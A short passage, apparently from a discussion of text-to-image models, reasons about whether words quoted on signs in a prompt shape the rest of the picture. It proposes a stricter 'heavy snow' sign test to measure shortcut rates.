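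This is good evidence that quoted words influence the rest of the picture. Whether it is a shortcut depends on what the prompt rules out. Real signs often describe their surroundings, and nothing in the bus station prompt rules out a suitcase. Similarly, in the earlier case, a digit influenced the colour only when the prompt left the colour open. A stricter test would put "heavy snow" on a sign in a scene that the prompt describes as sunny and dry. Snow on the ground would then contradict the prompt, and the share of pictures with snow on the ground would be a shortcut rate.
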